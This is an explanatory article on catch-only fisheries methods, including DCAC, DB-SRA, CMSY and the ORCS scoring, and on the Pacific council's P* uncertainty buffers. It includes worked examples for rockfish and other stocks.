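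This makes DCAC less sensitive to natural mortality (M) than many other methods. The result of the old potential-yield formula is proportional to M, so lowering M from 0.135 to 0.1 cuts it by 26 percent. The same change cuts the DCAC estimate for widow rockfish by 16 percent. In the modern assessment model, Taylor and Gertseva found that fixing M at 0.1 lowered MSY by 25 percent, from 6,746 to 5,073 tonnes. A change in M of this size is well within the range of disagreement. Kinneen and colleagues report that the estimate for females fell from 0.157 in the 2015 assessment to 0.144 in 2019 and 0.122 in 2025, then rose to 0.135 in the January 2026 revision.

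The choice of c can also reflect how much risk the user wants to take. In the 2007 draft, MacCall noted that c averaged 0.62 for assessed west coast groundfish, but used 0.5 because catch limits are meant to prevent overfishing and an average value would be too risky. With that c and D at 0.6, the draft's estimate for widow rockfish as of 1988 was about 4,500 tonnes. The published version's estimate, from the same catches and M, was 7,800 tonnes, which is what scientists would have calculated in the 1980s, when they still assumed that FMSY equalled M.

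The draft also repeats the calculation for every year up to 2000, holding D at 0.6. The results for the first few years mean little, because the stock could not have fallen that far so soon. From 1988 to 2000 the estimate rises only from 4,500 to 5,200 tonnes, while the plain average drops from 15,900 to about 10,400. A manager using the plain average would have needed decades of lower catches to dilute the windfall's effect on it.

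### Use on unassessed stocks

The first large application came when the Pacific council needed catch limits for 2011. In *Estimates of Sustainable Yield for 50 Data-Poor Stocks in the Pacific Coast*, Dick and MacCall (2010) calculated yields for 50 groundfish stocks, eight of them with DCAC. Most of the eight had incomplete catch records. Soupfin shark catches, for example, were already at their peak when the records began in the late 1930s. The ORCS Working Group, the panel that produced Berkson and colleagues' report, later recommended DCAC for stocks without the full catch history that a more elaborate method needs.

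Dick and MacCall started each record in the year when catches first rose sharply, because including earlier decades of trivial fishing would have lowered the average. They ended it in 1999 because regulations held catches down afterwards. This cutoff avoids the ratchet effect, as fixed reference years do.

For most species, they estimated natural mortality from the greatest age that anyone had recorded:

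ln(M) = 1.710 − 1.084 × ln(maximum age).

The equation that estimates natural mortality (M) from maximum age gives an M of about 0.08 for a fish that can live 50 years. The equation actually estimates deaths from all causes, including fishing, so it can overstate M for a heavily fished species, and DCAC then gives too high a yield. Dick and MacCall used a spread of 0.4 for M, although MacCall had argued a year earlier that assuming a spread below about 0.5 isn't justified for data-poor stocks.

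They also replaced the fixed 0.4 in the formula with a variable share for BMSY, centred on 0.4 for most fish and 0.25 for flatfish. They assumed a D of 0.6 for every DCAC stock, without stock-specific evidence. For a stock that began unfished, this means it has fallen to 40 percent of its original size, which is the council's target. The calculation therefore gives what the stock would yield if past fishing had left it at that target. The council adopted the results in April 2010 as part of the basis for its 2011–2012 overfishing limits.

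In an earlier draft, *Determining Yields and Reference Points for Data-Poor Stocks* (2010), Dick and MacCall compared DCAC with the MSY estimates for 28 assessed stocks and concluded that it worked for stocks whose breeding success varies but is not highly episodic. The comparison favoured DCAC because they centred D on the decline estimated in each assessment, and a user with an unassessed stock has no such estimate. Kinneen and colleagues describe the breeding of widow rockfish, the best-known success of DCAC, as apparently episodic, with long periods in which few young fish survive, so the species may not meet the condition on breeding.

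### Where the formula fails

MacCall recommends DCAC only for fish with natural mortality (M) of about 0.2 or less. Suppose a stock has lost half of its unfished biomass over 20 years and c is 1. If M is 0.05, the windfall equals 25 years of yield, and DCAC is 44 percent of the average catch. If M is 0.5, the windfall equals 2.5 years of yield, and DCAC is 89 percent of the average catch. The correction shrinks because a fast-growing stock replaces its lost biomass quickly. At high M, DCAC is therefore little different from average catch and has the same weaknesses. Low-mortality species, for which the correction matters most, also tend to be the hardest to rebuild after overfishing.

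Errors in the catch record also distort the estimate. Random errors in individual years partly cancel when added up, but a consistent bias does not, so if the record misses a fifth of the catch every year, the estimate is a fifth too low. For rockfish of the deep continental slope, Dick and MacCall estimated that boats discarded 0.98 tonnes for every tonne they kept. They assumed that half of the discarded fish died, as a placeholder pending better information. If all of them died, the true catch and the DCAC estimate would both be a third higher. Their main analysis nevertheless treated the catch as known without error.

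The most dangerous mistake is to use DCAC as a limit for a badly depleted stock. The formula estimates what the stock could have yielded at its typical size during the period, which may be far more than it can yield at the end. For redfish, the inputs imply an unfished biomass of about 493,000 tonnes, of which only 5 percent, or 24,600 tonnes, remained in 1988. Taking 9,856 tonnes in one year would have removed 40 percent of what remained, eight times the FMSY that MacCall assumed. Updating D hardly helps, because even with D at 1, which would mean that no fish were left, the formula would still allow about 9,600 tonnes a year.

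In the 2007 draft, MacCall suggested reducing the yield in proportion to biomass once a stock is below BMSY. Redfish stood at an eighth of BMSY, so the limit would have been about 1,230 tonnes. The 2009 paper omits this adjustment and says only that DCAC is not directly suitable for rebuilding plans. R Documentation's *DCACs*, the manual page for a software version of the rule, describes another remedy, which lowers the limit once the stock falls below 40 percent of its unfished size and stops fishing altogether at 10 percent. Both remedies require an estimate of how much of the stock remains, which a data-limited fishery lacks.

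The same gap makes D the weakest input. MacCall notes that if a fishery has an index of abundance, such as the catch per day of fishing, scientists can probably fit a conventional model and may not need DCAC at all. Without one, he suggests asking experienced fishermen or other experts, or assuming a precautionary value such as 0.5 if no one has an estimate. Their answers may need converting, because D measures the stock's decline as a share of its unfished size. A fisherman may correctly say that the stock has halved since he started, but if it was then at 60 percent of its unfished size, D is 0.3. Entering 0.5 instead of 0.3 would lower the 1988 widow rockfish estimate from about 9,800 tonnes to 7,800. Dick and MacCall's more elaborate method, which reconstructs the stock year by year, still needs an assumption about how much of the stock is left.

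## Can the state of a stock be inferred from catches or expert scoring?

A catch record shows the smallest size a stock could have started at. Suppose boats took 600 tonnes a year for 20 years from a previously unfished stock that grows at the same rate as the invented one in the earlier examples. If the stock had started below about 6,900 tonnes, it would have run out before the end of the record. But the record doesn't rule out a much larger stock. To judge the stock's current state, scientists need some further clue to how much of it is left. They have looked for one in expert opinion, the rise and fall of the catches, and facts about the fishery such as the price of the fish.

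### Replaying the fishery from its first year

Dick and MacCall extended DCAC into a method called depletion-based stock reduction analysis (DB-SRA), which reconstructs the stock year by year. It needs the total catch, including discards, for every year since fishing began. It also needs the age at which the fish mature, because young fish add to the stock's production only after that delay. As Berkson and colleagues describe it, the calculation goes like this:

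1. Draw a random value for each of four inputs: natural mortality (M), the ratio of FMSY to M, BMSY as a share of unfished biomass (B0), and depletion.
2. Multiply the first two to get FMSY. Together with the BMSY share, this fixes how much surplus the stock produces at any size, relative to B0.
3. Find the one value of B0 at which the stock, after all the recorded catches, ends at the depletion drawn in step 1.
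4. Discard the run if the stock would have had to fall below zero along the way.
5. Otherwise, record B0, MSY and the overfishing limit, which is FMSY times the current biomass.
6. Repeat many times and collect the results.

The middle value of the collected limits serves as the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

The table applies steps 2 to 5 to the 600-tonne fishery, without the delay for maturity. In every row, M is 0.1, FMSY equals M, and BMSY is half of B0; only the depletion differs. The last column gives the DCAC yield from the same inputs.

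| Depletion | B0 that fits (tonnes) | Biomass now | MSY | Overfishing limit | DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17,900 | 14,300 | 890 | 1,430 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 9,400 | 4,700 | 470 | 470 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 375 | 150 | 333 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the overfishing limit falls by 90 percent, but the DCAC yield falls by only a third. Unlike DCAC, DB-SRA bases the limit on the stock's present size. This makes DB-SRA much safer for a badly depleted stock, provided the user knows it is badly depleted.

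DB-SRA requires the user to specify at the start how depleted the stock is, but the user usually doesn't know, and scientists carry out assessments to find out. Berkson and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to undermine the method, but reply that every method for stocks with only a catch record needs a similar judgment, and that users of DB-SRA at least state theirs openly as a range. They also maintain that the range can be fairly vague without much loss of performance. In the example, though, a range from 0.2 to 0.8 produces limits that differ almost tenfold, and the middle of the results depends heavily on where the user centred the range. Berkson and colleagues advise against using DB-SRA to determine how depleted a stock is, since depletion is one of its inputs.

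Dick and MacCall checked DB-SRA against full assessments of 31 stocks. According to Berkson and colleagues, its limits were too high for some stocks and too low for others, and the average error depended on the type of fish. For flatfish, DB-SRA generally underestimated the overfishing limit by a factor of 0.55, so it would typically put a true limit of 100 tonnes at about 55. The factor was 0.83 for other fish with low vulnerability to overfishing, and there was little bias for highly vulnerable fish. Dick and MacCall corrected for these biases when they calculated limits for 42 unassessed groundfish stocks off the Pacific coast, 34 of them rockfish. The correction raises a flatfish limit by about 80 percent, but it removes only the average error and assumes that unassessed flatfish resemble the assessed ones.

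### Catch-MSY and the catch-ratio rule

Catch-MSY, which Steven Martell and Rainer Froese published in 2013, works in a similar way but needs fewer inputs. A computer draws thousands of pairs of values for B0 and for r, the rate at which a very small stock would grow. It runs each pair through the catch history and keeps those in which the stock survives and ends within an expected range of sizes. Each surviving pair gives an estimate of MSY:

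MSY = r × B0 / 4.

A small productive stock and a large unproductive one can both explain the same catches. For example, MSY is 500 tonnes whether r is 0.2 and B0 is 10,000 tonnes or r is 0.1 and B0 is 20,000 tonnes. Errors in the two values therefore partly cancel, so the method can give a reasonable MSY even when it gets both wrong.

An expert can supply the expected range of final stock sizes. If no expert is available, the software bases the range on the ratio of the latest catch to the highest catch on record. *Artefact and Artifice*, a 2022 study discussed below, lists CMSY's version of this rule. CMSY is the 2017 successor to Catch-MSY.

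| Latest catch as a share of the highest | Assumed share of B0 that remains |
|---|---|
| Over 80 percent | 40 to 80 percent |
| 50 to 80 percent | 20 to 60 percent |
| 35 to 50 percent | 1 to 40 percent |
| 15 to 35 percent | 1 to 30 percent |
| 5 to 15 percent | 1 to 20 percent |
| 5 percent or less | 1 to 10 percent |

If a fishery took 600 tonnes in its best year and 180 tonnes recently, the rule assumes that at most 30 percent of the stock remains, whether the catch fell because fish became scarce or because managers closed half of the fishing grounds. The rule also never assumes that more than 80 percent remains, so it underestimates a stock that has barely been fished.

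### Scoring a stock instead

Often nobody can reconstruct the full catch history that DB-SRA needs. Berkson and colleagues therefore recommended a hierarchy of methods for "only reliable catch stocks" (ORCS), meaning stocks with a trustworthy catch record and little else. Scientists should use DB-SRA where the record is complete, and otherwise DCAC if natural mortality is 0.2 or lower. If neither is suitable, they should use the group's own scoring method, the ORCS approach. As a last resort, managers can set one limit for several similar stocks together. Berkson and colleagues warned against overusing this option, because managers do not control the catch of each species separately during the season. They ranked the methods by how much information each uses, and had not tested the scoring method against stocks of known size.

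In the ORCS approach, experts score a stock from 1 to 3 on up to nine attributes, and higher scores suggest heavier fishing. A stock counts as lightly exploited if its average score is below 1.5, moderately exploited if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and heavily exploited if it is above 2.5. The experts may include fishermen and managers as well as scientists. The last column of the table below shows scores for an invented rockfish.

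| Attribute | Scores 1 if | Scores 3 if | Rockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed stocks in the same fishery | None are overfished | Many are overfished | 2 |
| Habitat that boats can fish | Under 50 percent | Over 75 percent | 3 |
| Behaviour, such as schooling | It makes capture unlikely | It makes capture likely | 3 |
| Body shape | The gear rarely holds the fish | The gear easily holds the fish | 2 |
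| Targeting | No boats target it | Boats actively target it | 2 |
| Natural mortality | Higher than the main species' | Lower than the main species' | 3 |
| Presence in catches | Sporadic | Frequent | 2 |
| Price per pound | Under $1 | Over $2.25 | 3 |
| Catch trend, if effort is steady | Never (stable or rising catches score 1.5) | Catches are falling | 1.5 |

The average is 2.39, so the rockfish counts as moderately exploited. If its catches had been falling, the average would have been 2.56 and the stock would have counted as heavily exploited.

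In the ORCS approach, scientists get an overfishing limit by multiplying a measure of past catch by 2.0 for a lightly exploited stock, 1.0 for a moderately exploited one and 0.5 for a heavily exploited one. If the average catch is 400 tonnes, the limit is 800, 400 or 200 tonnes. These limits are higher than those under the 1998 rule, partly because the 1998 multipliers already include some caution. Under ORCS, managers deduct separately for uncertainty afterwards.

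The group did not expect the scoring to be very accurate. It suggested that a success rate above 70 percent would be acceptable and recommended that regions adjust the scores, weights and thresholds to suit their own fisheries.

### Where 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 come from

The three categories come from an idea called "pretty good yield", which MacCall proposed and the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn developed. A stock can produce at least 80 percent of MSY over a wide range of sizes, so managers can do reasonably well without knowing its size precisely. Berkson and colleagues worked out the range with a standard production curve, in which x is the stock's biomass as a share of B0:

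long-run yield / MSY = 14.93 × (x − x^1.2).

The yield peaks when x is about 0.4 and is at least 80 percent of MSY when x is between 0.19 and 0.65. The group treated stocks within this range as moderately exploited, those above it as lightly exploited, and those below it as heavily exploited.

The scalars follow from the same curve. The table shows the catch and the fishing rate that would hold the stock at each of several sizes indefinitely.

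| Share of B0 that remains | Catch as a share of MSY | Fishing rate as a multiple of FMSY | Ideal scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 34 percent | 2.70 | 0.37 |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| 40 percent | 100 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 66 percent | 79 percent | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| 90 percent | 28 percent | 0.13 | 3.57 |

For a heavily exploited stock, the ideal scalar lowers the fishing rate to FMSY. It averages 0.48 for stocks between 5 and 20 percent of B0, which the group rounded to 0.5. For a lightly exploited stock, the ideal scalar raises the catch to MSY. It averages 1.98 for stocks between 66 and 90 percent of B0, which the group rounded to 2.0. For a stock at 90 percent of B0, raising the fishing rate to FMSY instead would multiply the catch by about eight, and the stock would soon shrink.

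Because each scalar is an average, it can be quite wrong even when the experts choose the right category. A stock at 66 percent of B0 needs a scalar of 1.27, and doubling its catch would raise it to 157 percent of MSY. The moderate category has a similar problem at its lower end. If steady catches are holding a stock at 21 percent of B0, the fishing rate is about 1.6 times FMSY. A scalar of 1.0 would make that catch the overfishing limit, although fishing above FMSY is already overfishing by definition. The group offered the scalars as a starting point for discussion.

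### The test on 193 assessed stocks

*The refined ORCS approach* (Free, Jensen and colleagues, 2017) tested the scoring on 193 stocks from around the world that already had full assessments. It used an expanded list of fourteen attributes that scientists advising the South Atlantic council had drawn up in 2012, and compared the resulting categories with biomass estimates from the assessments. A stock counted as underexploited if its biomass was more than 1.5 times BMSY, overexploited if it was less than half of BMSY, and fully exploited in between.

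The scoring rated 190 of the 193 stocks fully exploited and the other three overexploited. Only one of those three was actually overexploited, the weakfish of the US Mid-Atlantic, which was at 13 percent of BMSY. The scoring identified none of the 68 stocks that the assessments showed were underexploited. Overall, it classified 94 stocks correctly, one fewer than if it had rated every stock fully exploited.

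Averaging explains much of this failure. For a stock to average more than 2.5 across fourteen attributes, at least eight must score 3, even if none scores 1. An average below 1.5, which would class the stock as underexploited, is even harder to reach. Nearly every stock scored 3 for habitat open to fishing, every stock scored 2 for body shape, and the lowest possible score for behaviour was 2. A stock with those scores could average below 1.5 only if at most two of the other eleven attributes scored above their minimum.

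Free and colleagues tested a fixed version of the approach, without the expert adjustments that the original group had encouraged. They suggest that thresholds of 1.75 and 2.25 might have worked better. But the scoring had also failed when experts were closely involved. Scientists in the US Southeast scored 20 stocks, and all 20 were rated fully exploited, though the scientists believed that the stocks ranged from underexploited to overexploited.

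The researchers then replaced the average with a statistical model that combines thousands of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. They fitted the model to 155 of the stocks and tested it on the other 38. It classified 74 percent of the test stocks correctly, clearly better than the 50 percent it would have achieved by labeling every stock fully exploited. But it identified only three of the six overexploited stocks, where a mistake does the most harm. A rate based on six stocks is very uncertain. In the larger training set, the model identified 62 percent of the overexploited stocks.

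The price of the fish contributed about a third of the model's predictive power, followed by the condition of other stocks in the fishery and how actively boats target the species. Recent trends in catch contributed little. In the model, fish that appear only sporadically in catches were more likely to be overexploited, whereas the original scoring had treated rarity as a sign of light fishing.

Free and colleagues also looked for the scalars that best reproduced the overfishing limits in the assessments. The table shows their median scalars applied to the ten-year catch series used earlier, which has a mean of 420 tonnes.

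| Judged state | Original ORCS limit | Refined calculation | Refined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underexploited | 840 | 1.90 × 90th percentile of all years | 1,060 |
| Fully exploited | 420 | 2.16 × 25th percentile of the last ten years | 670 |
| Overexploited | 210 | 1.56 × 10th percentile of all years | 399 |

The refined limits are higher in every category, possibly because managers already restrict catches from many assessed stocks, so boats take less than the overfishing limit. Boats in an unregulated fishery may not stay below that limit, and the refined scalars would then allow them to catch too much.

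The researchers recommend lower scalars to guard against misclassification, but these helped only slightly for the 11 overexploited stocks on which they could test the limits. With the median scalars, the calculated limit was too high for five of the 11, and up to 8.7 times the assessment's figure. With the most cautious scalars they tried, it was still too high for four, and up to 3.4 times the figure. The same scalars reduced the share of underexploited stocks with an excessive limit from 46 to 5 percent, so they sacrificed the most yield from the stocks that least needed protection.

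### How well catches reveal stock status

Catches can fall for many reasons other than a shortage of fish. *Blood from a stone*, a review of catch-only methods by Free, Jensen and colleagues (2020), mentions new regulations, fuel prices, the exclusion of foreign fleets and civil war. Some studies counted a stock as collapsed once its catch fell below a tenth of its highest recorded level, and concluded that 24 to 36 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed. The figure was 8 to 14 percent in studies that used biomass estimates from stock assessments.

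The review compared 11 methods, including Catch-MSY, CMSY and the refined ORCS approach, on 135 assessed stocks and about 5,500 simulated ones. It left out DCAC and DB-SRA, which scientists use mainly to calculate limits. On the simulated stocks, the methods' median errors in estimating biomass relative to BMSY ranged from 32 to 60 percent. In similar simulations by other researchers, full assessments had errors of 9 to 16 percent with good length and age data, and 7 to 33 percent with poorer data.

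The best method overall was a "superensemble", a statistical model that combines the estimates of four catch-only methods and learns which are more reliable for each kind of catch history. Its error was 32 percent, about the same as that of a full assessment with poor data. However, its developers had trained it on the same simulated stocks used to test it. The refined ORCS approach was best at sorting real stocks into categories, but it had also been fitted to most of those stocks. Testing on assessed stocks may be misleading too, because they tend to be more valuable and in better condition than the unassessed stocks the methods are meant for.

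*Artefact and Artifice* (2022) examines what determines a catch-only model's estimates. For 85 assessed stocks, the researchers used a standard population model that they could run with an index of abundance or with catches alone. The catch-only version imitated CMSY, including its rule for guessing the remaining stock from the ratio of the latest catch to the highest catch. They also tried that rule without any population model.

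The test measured how well each approach separated stocks above BMSY from stocks below it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. The model with an abundance index scored between 0.76 and 0.80. The catch-only model and the rule by itself both scored about 0.65, so modeling the whole catch history added almost nothing to the rule's comparison of two catches. With the rule supplying the final stock size, the model also classed every stock as overfished.

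The catch-only model did better when the researchers gave it the correct final depletion, which is what it is supposed to estimate. Even then, it could not be used to determine whether current fishing was above or below FMSY. The abundance index in the comparison came from the assessments and was free of bias, so a real survey would probably help less than these scores suggest. The use of this index does not affect the finding that the catch-only model and the simple rule performed almost equally.

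### What the defenders reply

Some of the criticism concerns uses that the designers had advised against. *New developments in the analysis of catch time series* (Froese, Winker and colleagues, 2023) defends Catch-MSY by pointing out that Martell and Froese told users to rely only on its estimate of MSY. The original method tends to underestimate r and overestimate B0, and these errors distort FMSY and BMSY. Several later tests, including the 2020 comparison of 11 methods, still evaluated it on its estimates of stock status.

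CMSY was also meant to estimate status. To correct the bias, it takes its best estimate from the more productive of the surviving pairs instead of the centre. Froese and colleagues cite a test by Bouch and colleagues (2021) in which CMSY, with its default settings, came within 50 percent of the official biomass for 14 of 17 stocks. A method that also used abundance data did so for only six. But that standard is loose. For a stock that is really at 40 percent of B0, estimates of 21 percent and 59 percent would both pass. In their 2020 comparison, Free and colleagues rated CMSY a poor classifier of status for both real and simulated stocks.

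The latest version, CMSY++, replaces the catch-ratio rule with a neural network trained on 400 catch histories to relate catch patterns to stock size. Froese and colleagues compared it with a model that also uses abundance data. For 94 percent of the stocks, that model's estimate of final biomass fell within the approximate 95 percent confidence limits of CMSY++. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the network was trained on the same 400 stocks and the two models share most of their assumptions. Wide confidence limits also make agreement easier.

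The two sides are close on the main point. Froese and colleagues accept that, without abundance data or a long catch history, CMSY++ depends strongly on the depletion ranges the user supplies. They describe the neural network as a convenience and urge users to replace its suggestions with independent knowledge of each stock. *Artefact and Artifice* likewise concludes that the default rules are unsuitable for classifying stocks. The two sides still disagree about how often anyone has independent knowledge good enough to replace the defaults.

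Cope, a scientist at NOAA Fisheries, gives a more limited defence in *The good practices of practicable alchemy in the stock assessment continuum* (2023). He compares data-limited methods to alchemy because their users hope to turn poor information into precise results. He would use catch-based methods to explore sustainable catches but not to determine stock status, because status is one of their inputs. He also says that waiting for better data is no reason to do nothing. He advises trying several central values for depletion, because widening the range around one value can leave the user's original guess in place.

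The 600-tonne example partly supports Cope's distinction. As depletion goes from 0.2 to 0.8, estimated MSY falls from 890 to 375 tonnes, a factor of 2.4, while the overfishing limit falls by a factor of almost ten. Catches are therefore a better guide to a stock's long-run yield than to how much boats can safely take next year, which is what managers have to limit.

Managers who act on a catch-only estimate also make the next one less reliable. If they cut the limit from 600 tonnes to 180, the lower catch will count as a sign of depletion under the catch-ratio rule, even while the stock recovers. Free and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 that managers use catch-only methods temporarily, while collecting data such as fish sizes or ages. CMSY++ can use an abundance index with as few as two observations. If the index shows a clear trend, the user can relax or drop the assumption about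 final depletion.

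## How much should a limit be cut for uncertainty?

An overfishing limit is an estimate, so US councils reduce it to allow for uncertainty before they set a legal limit. The most explicit way to choose the reduction is the P* ("P-star") method, which the Pacific council has used since its 2011–2012 limits. Managers choose P*, the probability of overfishing they will accept, and scientists decide how uncertain the estimate is. A formula then gives the acceptable biological catch from these two values.

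### The P* formula

The method treats the true overfishing limit as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here centred on the logarithm of the estimate with standard deviation sigma. The true limit is therefore as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than twice it. If sigma is 0.72, the true limit lies within a factor of about 2.1 of the estimate two times in three. If sigma is 1.44, the factor is 4.2.

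A catch causes overfishing if the true limit turns out to be lower than the catch. To keep the chance of that at P*, managers need the point on the bell curve with a share P* of the area below it:

acceptable catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(z × sigma).

Here z is the standard normal quantile of P*, which is −0.1257 for a P* of 0.45 and −0.2533 for 0.40. Until 2020 the Pacific council used a sigma of 0.72 for stocks with moderate data and 1.44 for stocks with little more than a catch record. The invented stock, with an overfishing limit of 500 tonnes, would have had these acceptable catches:

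| Sigma | P* | Factor | Acceptable catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.45 | exp(−0.1257 × 0.72) = 0.913 | 457 |
| 1.44 | 0.45 | exp(−0.1257 × 1.44) = 0.834 | 417 |
| 1.44 | 0.40 | exp(−0.2533 × 1.44) = 0.694 | 347 |

### Where sigma comes from

The Pacific council sorts its stocks into three categories. Category 1 stocks have full assessments, category 2 stocks have simpler assessments that still use length data or an index of abundance, and category 3 stocks have overfishing limits based on historical catch, including limits set with DCAC and DB-SRA.

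Only the category 1 value comes from data. Stephen Ralston and colleagues estimated the original figure, 0.36, in 2011 from how much successive assessments of the same stocks differed in their estimates of past biomass. The council's scientists then doubled it for category 2 and quadrupled it for category 3, to get 0.72 and 1.44. According to the Gulf Council inventory, no formal analysis supports these multiples.

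The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) revised the values. This time the scientists measured disagreement about the overfishing limit itself, which gave 0.439. They scaled this up to 0.50 because the analysis covered only some of the species. They kept the multiples of two and four, so the category 3 value rose from 1.44 to 2.0 without any new information about category 3 stocks.

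They also made sigma grow as an assessment ages:

sigma = baseline × (1 + 0.075 × (years since assessment − 1)).

The rate of 7.5 percent a year comes from projecting each stock forward twice, once from the best estimate of its size and once from a pessimistic one, and measuring how fast the two projections diverged. A full or update assessment restarts the count of years, but adding recent catches to an old model does not.

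| Category | Sigma until 2020 | Sigma now, years 1 to 10 | Deduction at P* 0.45 | Deduction at P* 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 to 0.84 | 6.1 to 10.0 percent | 11.9 to 19.1 percent |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.00 to 1.68 | 11.8 to 19.0 percent | 22.4 to 34.6 percent |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 22.2 percent | 39.8 percent |

Sigma stays at 2.0 for category 3 because the scientists reasoned that the overfishing limits there are constant. That reason is weak, since the stock may change over a decade even if the estimate doesn't.

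These values still applied in 2026. Pacific sardine had no new assessment that year, so the scientists carried over its overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes. They also switched to the category 3 sigma, because sardines have short generations and an old estimate soon becomes unreliable. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Sardine Specifications and Management Measures for 2026–27* (2026), the acceptable catch at a P* of 0.45 was 3,613 tonnes. With the baseline category 1 sigma, it would have been about 4,360 tonnes. The choice didn't affect how much boats could catch, because the council was following a rebuilding plan and set the legal limit at 2,200 tonnes.

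The deduction for longspine thornyhead, a deepwater rockfish relative, shows the effect of an assessment's age. It was 37 percent in 2025, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) lists it as 39.4 percent for 2027 and 39.8 percent for 2028. These figures fit a P* of 0.40 and a category 2 sigma that rises with age to a maximum of 2.0, so that a very old assessment is treated as no more certain than a catch record.

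The Pacific Fishery Management Council may soon replace its single baseline for each category with a finer scale. A September draft of its *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026), due for adoption in November, divides category 1 into levels of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and category 2 into levels of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25, and leaves category 3 at 2.0. The best category 2 assessments would then get the same deduction as the worst in category 1.

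Reviewers would choose the step by judging the data, the model's fit and the state of the ecosystem. Signs that a species is unusually productive would help to lower sigma, and signs of low productivity would help to raise it. This use of ecosystem evidence is odd, because such signs suggest that the estimated limit is too low or too high but don't change how precise the estimate is.

### The 50 percent ceiling

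Federal guidelines don't let a council accept more than a 50 percent chance of overfishing. At 50 percent, z is zero, so the deduction is zero whatever sigma is. Just below 50 percent, z is so small that even a very large sigma produces a small deduction. The table gives the acceptable catch, in tonnes, when the estimated overfishing limit is 500.

| P* | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.0 | Sigma 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
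| 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.49 | 494 | 488 | 476 |
| 0.45 | 470 | 441 | 389 |
| 0.40 | 441 | 388 | 301 |
| 0.30 | 385 | 296 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 328 | 216 | 93 |

With a sigma of 2.0, the true limit could easily be 70 tonnes or 3,700. At a P* of 0.45, the required deduction is only 22 percent, which looks small next to that range.

This is because P* is the chance that a limit is too high, regardless of how much too high. Suppose boats catch the whole acceptable amount at a P* of 0.45. The chance that they take more than twice the true overfishing limit is about 6.5 percent in category 1 and 32 percent in category 3, where it would be only slightly higher, at 36 percent, with no deduction. To lower the category 3 chance to 6.5 percent, the council would have to reduce P* to about 0.12, which would cut the acceptable catch from 389 tonnes to 49. MacCall's aim of a low probability of greatly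 exceeding MSY is therefore much more demanding than the legal test, and would close most of the fishery for a stock this uncertain.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council caps P* at 0.45. In a 2025 report on making catch limits more flexible, staff of the council and the National Marine Fisheries Service considered raising the cap to 0.499. They noted that several other councils choose 0.40 or lower, while the North Pacific council allows 0.49. Moving from 0.45 to 0.499 would raise the acceptable catch by 6 percent for a newly assessed category 1 stock and by 28 percent for a category 3 stock. The increase would be largest for the stocks that scientists know least about, and the difference between the categories would almost disappear.

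The acceptable catch for widow rockfish has already been set closer to the overfishing limit than that. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's decision summary, *June 12-15, 2026* (2026), lists an overfishing limit of 6,239 tonnes for 2027 and 2028 and an acceptable catch of 6,238 tonnes. The usual deduction for a recent category 1 assessment would have been about 400 tonnes. The council relied on federal guidance that lets managers phase in a large change over up to three years, provided the catch never exceeds the overfishing limit. Its scientists said the approach was justifiable only in this case.

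### Larger deductions for poorer data

Most councils have a tier system, but the deduction for a stock with only a catch record varies widely. The table draws mainly on the 2019 Gulf Council inventory.

| Council | Deduction for stocks with only a catch record |
|---|---|
| Pacific | 22 percent at P* 0.45, 40 percent at P* 0.40 |
| North Pacific (groundfish) | At least 25 percent |
| Gulf of Mexico, catches probably safe | One standard deviation of past catches |
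| Gulf of Mexico, catches possibly too high | 25 percent |
| Western Pacific, no reliable estimate of MSY | None, 33 percent or 67 percent of median recent catch, depending on the judged state of the stock |

The Gulf and Western Pacific entries are defaults or fixed rules for the least-known stocks, and they start from different catch figures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Regions also differ in how the deduction changes between tiers. North Pacific managers deduct a quarter from the average catch for stocks in the bottom tier, and a quarter from the fishing rate one tier up, where scientists have reliable estimates of biomass and natural mortality. A survey that moves a stock between these two tiers may therefore change the overfishing limit, but it does not make the deduction noticeably smaller. A draft rule for the Caribbean used smaller multiples than the Pacific's,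 with a sigma at least 1.5 times the minimum for stocks with moderate data and twice the minimum for those with poor or outdated assessments.

### Does the deduction lead to better data?

Part of the argument for tiers is that they give fishermen a reason to support surveys, carry observers and report accurately, because the limit is cut more when less is known about the stock.

In the Pacific system, the reward is modest. Suppose an assessment moves the invented stock from category 3 to category 2 and leaves its overfishing limit at 500 tonnes. At a P* of 0.45, the acceptable catch rises by 13 percent, from 389 tonnes to 441. But the assessment will also produce a new overfishing limit, and if that is more than 12 percent lower than the old one, the acceptable catch will fall. An error of 12 percent is small for a catch-only method, so fishermen's gain or loss depends far more on the new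 estimate than on the smaller deduction.

The few stocks known to have moved up a category are vermilion, sunset and squarespot rockfish, which went from category 3 to category 2 after assessments in 2021. The deduction for uncertainty, which is the gap between the overfishing limit and the legal limit, shrank for their group of southern shelf rockfish, though the group's legal limit still fell by 10 percent between 2020 and 2025. The joint staff report does not link the decision to assess these species to the size of the deduction, so they are not evidence that the prospect of a smaller deduction prompted the assessments. Most other shelf rockfish remain in category 3, with limits that go back to a 2011 analysis.

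Stocks can apparently move down a category as well. English sole had an overfishing limit of 11,175 tonnes in 2025 and a deduction of 20.5 percent, which fits an ageing category 2 assessment. For 2027 and 2028, the overfishing limit is a constant 4,072 tonnes and the deduction is 22.2 percent, the category 3 figure at a P* of 0.45. Splitnose rockfish follows a similar pattern.

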